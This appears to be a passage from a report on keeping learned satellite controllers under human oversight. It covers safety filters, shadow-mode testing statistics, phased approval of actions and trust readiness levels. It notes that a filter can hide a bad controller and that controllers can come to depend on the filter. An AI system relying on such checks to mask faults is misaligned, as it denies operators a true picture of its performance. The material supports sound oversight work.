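*An intelligent satellite must do nothing well* (Pilone and Bucchioni, 2026) reports a larger test, in which decision-making software controlled a simulated satellite. The satellite had to inspect an object while staying out of a zone around it, and a filter applied the same braking rule as in the example above. The satellite entered the zone in 33 per cent of runs without the filter and in none of 2,000 runs with it. With the filter, it still inspected 99.2 per cent of the object on average, so the filter kept it out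 of the zone without stopping the inspection.

Training a network to respect a limit apparently does not guarantee that it will. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint*, Yang and Ben-Larbi (2026) rewarded a network for keeping a sensor pointed away from a forbidden direction. They concluded from simulations that the reward alone could not guarantee the sensor would stay away, but that a barrier-function filter could.

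STARS also tested its software on physical equipment. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) describes tests that used drones in place of satellites, exposing the controller and filter to real disturbances. Hobbs and colleagues report that the system stayed on task and within its limits. On processors suitable for satellites, the controllers and most versions of the filter took less than 2 milliseconds per decision, fast enough to check ten actions a second.

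There is less evidence from orbit. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that chose where a small satellite should point. In flight, it kept a sensor pointed away from the Sun, much as ground tests had predicted. However, the paper leaves the analysis of how the safety limits performed to a future paper, so the main evidence for these filters still comes from simulations and laboratory tests.

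### When the limits or measurements are wrong

A filter calculates its margins from measurements, which can be wrong. When DART hit its target, its software still put the two 130 metres apart and separating at 0.3 metres per second. With the braking from the example, a filter using those figures would have calculated a margin of

√(2 × 0.01 × 130) + 0.3 ≈ 1.9 metres per second

and would not have intervened. A filter therefore needs measurements that are independent of the controller's.

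Engineers can allow for small sensor errors by subtracting a buffer from the measured distance. Suppose the sensor reads 50 metres with a standard deviation of 5 metres. If the filter subtracts 10 metres, the permitted speed falls from 1 to 0.89 metres per second, and there is about a 2 per cent chance that the target is closer than assumed. Subtracting 15 metres lowers the speed to 0.84 metres per second and the chance to about 0.1 per cent. *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises earlier filters for inspection satellites because they guarantee safety only for an assumed model and do not let mission designers choose an acceptable probability of failure. The buffer calculation gives such a probability, but only if engineers know how large the sensor's errors are.

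The filter must also correctly predict what an action will do. A filter that relied on Hitomi's faulty table of thruster numbers would have ordered more braking and made the rotation worse.

Limits can also conflict. A satellite might have to turn its solar panels to the Sun to save its battery, but that could also point its sensor at the Sun. If no action satisfies every limit, the calculation has no solution. In the simulations by McQuinn and colleagues, the satellite then carried out the unfiltered proposal. That would be dangerous on a real satellite if the controller had caused the problem, and a tested backup action would be safer.

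To avoid such dead ends, the team allowed one limit to be broken, with a large penalty in the calculation. They chose the requirement to keep the antenna pointed at the Earth, reasoning that a satellite only needs to communicate at certain times, and did not count violations of it as failures. When they repeated one run and relaxed the sensor's limit instead, the sensor pointed too close to the Sun.

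A satellite that turns its antenna away during a pass may lose contact just when operators want to intervene, so they might prefer to enforce the limit that protects communication during passes and relax it at other times. The STARS interface lets operators rank the limits, change their values and switch them on or off. This gives them more control, but they could also relax the wrong limit or forget to switch one back on.

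A safety filter cannot protect against a danger that nobody has described. For example, a list of limits might cover temperature, fuel and distance but leave out light from a thruster that blinds a neighbouring satellite's camera. The satellite would then appear to be safely within every limit while it damaged its neighbour.

### Whether operators learn of an intervention

A safety filter can hide a bad controller. If the controller proposes a collision course every hour and the filter corrects it every time, the telemetry shows a satellite that never breaks a limit. STARS found that neural controllers trained with a filter can come to depend on it in risky situations unless the training penalises them for each intervention.

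The number of interventions is therefore a useful measure of the controller. *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Whitney and Melville, 2025) cites a simulation in which a learned policy never triggered run-time assurance, while a rule-based one triggered it at a rate of 6.85 per cent. Operators could watch for a rise in interventions, but they would still have to find out whether the controller had got worse, a sensor had drifted or the satellite had entered a situation its designers did not expect.

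Satellites could report interventions without using much of their downlink. A filter that checks ten actions a second makes 864,000 checks a day. Suppose it changes 1 per cent of the actions and stores 100 values of 16 bits for each change, including the time, the limit, the original and replacement actions, and the sensor readings. These records would total about 14 megabits a day, or 4 per cent of what the slow link in the earlier example can carry.

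Hobbs and colleagues designed a timeline for STARS that shows when the filter intervened and which limit caused it. They developed the interface with feedback from members of the US Space Force, but in their 2025 paper, they left testing its effectiveness to a future study with experienced satellite operators. Until operators have used the interface to diagnose faults, the STARS results are much stronger evidence that the filter works than that people can supervise it.

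Watchdog software can warn operators before a controller fails. In the 2026 flight test, it monitored activity inside the neural network to predict whether the satellite would meet its requirements. The predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, and the satellite stopped pointing within 30 degrees of its target after about 1,250 seconds. The network was turning the satellite away to protect the sensor from the Sun, so the warning was about a reasonable compromise, not a malfunction.

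Six minutes would be enough for onboard software to switch to another controller, but operators could use the warning only if the satellite was in contact with them. The published example covers only one event, so it cannot show how often the watchdog would raise a false alarm.

### Six phases from simulation to autonomy

Whitney and Melville propose six phases for handing decisions to onboard software. They tried the first four with a learned program on LIME, a small satellite that a third party owned and operated. The program could let the satellite drift, turn its solar panels to the Sun, or slow its reaction wheels.

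| Phase | What happens | Experience with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineers train and test the software in simulation | The simulation slowed the wheels with thrusters, but LIME uses magnetic coils |
| 2 | Engineers try to explain its choices in terms operators understand | The choices first looked random, and later the software nearly always drifted |
| 3 | The software runs on a ground copy of the satellite's equipment | The team added a way to replace files after launch |
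| 4 | The software runs on the satellite without authority to act | Some telemetry arrived in the wrong columns or units |
| 5 | The software recommends actions, and a person approves each one | Not yet tried |
| 6 | The software acts alone within approved types of action | Not yet tried |

Before the software runs on a satellite, operators can also replay old telemetry from a similar satellite and judge what the software would have done. For the second phase, the researchers varied the battery charge and wheel speeds step by step and plotted the action the software chose for each combination. It should turn the satellite towards the Sun when the battery is almost empty, for example. The tests quickly revealed that the software ignored obvious dangers. However, this method treats the network as a black box and shows its behaviour only in the situations that engineers try.

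The team shrank the simulated battery and lowered the wheels' speed limit so that the program would have to react sooner. The program still drifted in most situations. The team went on to the later phases anyway, which was safe because the program had no authority. They plan to repeat the first four phases until it passes.

The LIME trial is therefore evidence that the process works, but not that the software does. The trial found faults that simulation had missed, such as wheel speeds in the wrong columns, without endangering the satellite. By the time of the paper, the team had written a full correction but had not yet installed it in orbit.

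Software can reach orbit long before operators have reason to trust it, so *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) rates trust separately from technical readiness. Its trust readiness levels depend on who finds the system's performance acceptable and understandable.

| Trust readiness level | Who has to accept and understand the system |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Its designer |
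| 3–4 | A tester, eventually in several conditions, including ones that could cause errors |
| 5–7 | An operator, first in simulation and finally in real operations |
| 8 | An operator in several conditions, including ones known to cause errors |
| 9 | The whole community of operators |

LIME's program would rank barely above the lowest levels of this scale, although it was running in orbit. The paper warns of overconfidence when trust is high and technical readiness is low.

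### How many decisions shadow mode needs

In the fourth phase, LIME's program ran in shadow mode, meaning it received live data but could not act. AstroForge's software is to run the same way on DeepSpace-2. Similarly, the team for AEGIS, the Mars rovers' target-selection software, had it carry out more and more of its planning steps before letting it take a measurement.

Operators can compare the system's choices with their own and count the disagreements. If *n* independent decisions contain no errors, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*, the formula used earlier for Hivemind's commands. The table uses Hivemind's pace of 189 commands a day.

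| Error rate to rule out | Decisions without an error | Time at 189 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 16 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 43 years |

After a single error, operators would need about 4,700 decisions in total, instead of 3,000, to keep the bound at 1 in 1,000. A hundred satellites with the same software would collect decisions a hundred times faster, but those in similar orbits often face the same conditions, so their decisions are not fully independent.

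People may start to trust a system long before they have this much evidence. Hobbs and colleagues describe a European Space Agency (ESA) rover test in Chile's Atacama Desert, where the team moved on to more ambitious autonomous tasks after the rover had performed well for several days.

The total number of decisions on which a program and the operators agree can also be misleading, because most decisions are easy. Suppose a system like LIME's makes 3,000 decisions. Drifting is correct in 2,870 of them, turning to the Sun in 100 and slowing the wheels in 30. A program that always drifts would agree with the operators almost 96 per cent of the time but would eventually lose the satellite. Even if a program got all 3,000 right, there would be much stronger evidence of its reliability in some situations than in others.

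| Correct action | Decisions without an error | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | 2,870 | 0.1% |
| Turn to the Sun | 100 | 3% |
| Slow the wheels | 30 | 10% |

Judging the software by its agreement with operators also assumes that the operators chose correctly. If they photograph a coast when the software would have photographed a volcano, either choice might be better. DORRE, a proposed mission with eight small satellites, would avoid this problem by giving students and onboard software the same events and scoring both on cost, speed, quality and risk.

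Shadow mode also fails to test how the software handles the consequences of its own decisions. If operators always recharge the battery at 60 per cent, while the software would wait until 40 per cent, the battery never falls that low in shadow mode. Nobody sees whether the software would really recharge it then. Hobbs, Bissonnette and their co-authors criticise tests with recorded data for the same reason and recommend simulations in which each decision affects the next.

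For a comparison to be useful, the satellite must also send down the data the software received. LIME's link was too limited at first, so the team sent only the chosen actions and left out most of the telemetry. They then had trouble matching the actions to the satellite's condition, and added the missing telemetry back once they had permission to send more data.

Tests can also use real manoeuvres with little risk. Hobbs and colleagues describe a test in which two spacecraft fly 50 kilometres apart while their software treats the distance as 1 kilometre. The software's manoeuvres are real and affect its later decisions, but a mistake is very unlikely to cause a collision.

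### Approving types of action in advance

In the fifth phase, a satellite that is out of contact has to wait for a person's approval. The sixth phase avoids this delay by letting operators approve a type of action in advance, such as turning toward the Sun, while they continue to review others.

Whitney and Melville expect operators to let the program take more actions without approval as their confidence grows. In the example, 3,000 correct decisions would be a reasonable basis for letting the program drift without approval, but 30 would be a weak basis for letting it slow the wheels.

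The harm an action can do matters as much as the number of successful decisions. In *An Architecture for Trusted Long-Duration Satellite Autonomy*, Ludwig, Tuohy and colleagues limit their planned software, LASSO, to actions that are reversible or have limited and well-understood consequences. They exclude a permanent switch to a backup reaction wheel, but their example response to wheel friction includes switching to a backup wheel, which they count as having no irreversible side effects. The difference is presumably whether the satellite can switch back, so "use the backup wheel" is too vague for operators to approve.

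Actions that are normally harmless can also cause problems when they are repeated or badly timed. A satellite allowed to make burns of one centimetre per second could empty its tank with a thousand of them. Turning to the Sun is normally safe, but it could interrupt a pass or expose a sensor. Operators would therefore have to attach conditions to each approval, such as a daily fuel allowance and no turns during a pass. Run-time assurance can enforce those conditions, so the two methods work better together than alone.

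### Whether limits can replace explanations

If a monitor reliably keeps a satellite safe, operators may not need to know why the satellite's neural controller chose a particular turn. Hobbs and colleagues argued in 2022 that operators will trust a system that can recognise danger in time to stop safely. The Mars rover Curiosity checks its condition eight times a second while driving and stops if it exceeds a limit such as its maximum tilt, so its operators can trust that stop without reconstructing every choice the driving software made.

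This argument is strongest for dangers that are easy to measure. In the braking example, an accurate, independent distance sensor, a known braking force and a simple formula are enough to prevent a collision, whatever the controller's objective. An explanation from the controller would make the approach little safer, and a plausible but false one could make it more dangerous by persuading operators to relax the limit.

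The same 2022 paper says that operators need to understand a system's methods and purpose to trust it appropriately. A satellite can stay within safety limits, such as those on distance and battery charge, and still fail at its job by photographing the wrong coast every day. LASSO's designers require clear justifications for its decisions as well as limits on its actions, but the part of the software that would provide the justifications existed only as a design.

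Operators also need to know why a limit is blocking an action when they decide where to set it. Suppose the satellite with the weakening battery has a filter that protects a reserve of 60 watt-hours, and the filter rejects the picture of the coast every night. Lowering the reserve to 55 watt-hours would allow the picture. That may be sensible if the original reserve was larger than necessary, but it could be dangerous if the battery is failing. Operators can see from the record of interventions which limit stopped the picture, but they still have to find out why the energy is low.

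Enforced limits reduce how often operators need an explanation before the satellite acts. For decisions within well-tested limits, they can usually study the reasons later, if at all. They need reasons much sooner when the filter that enforces the limits intervenes unusually often, when two limits conflict, or when someone wants to approve a new type of action. In those cases, the most useful explanation is often a record of the measurements, the proposed action and the limit it would have broken. Operators can check this record against other telemetry even if nobody can explain the neural network that produced the proposed action.
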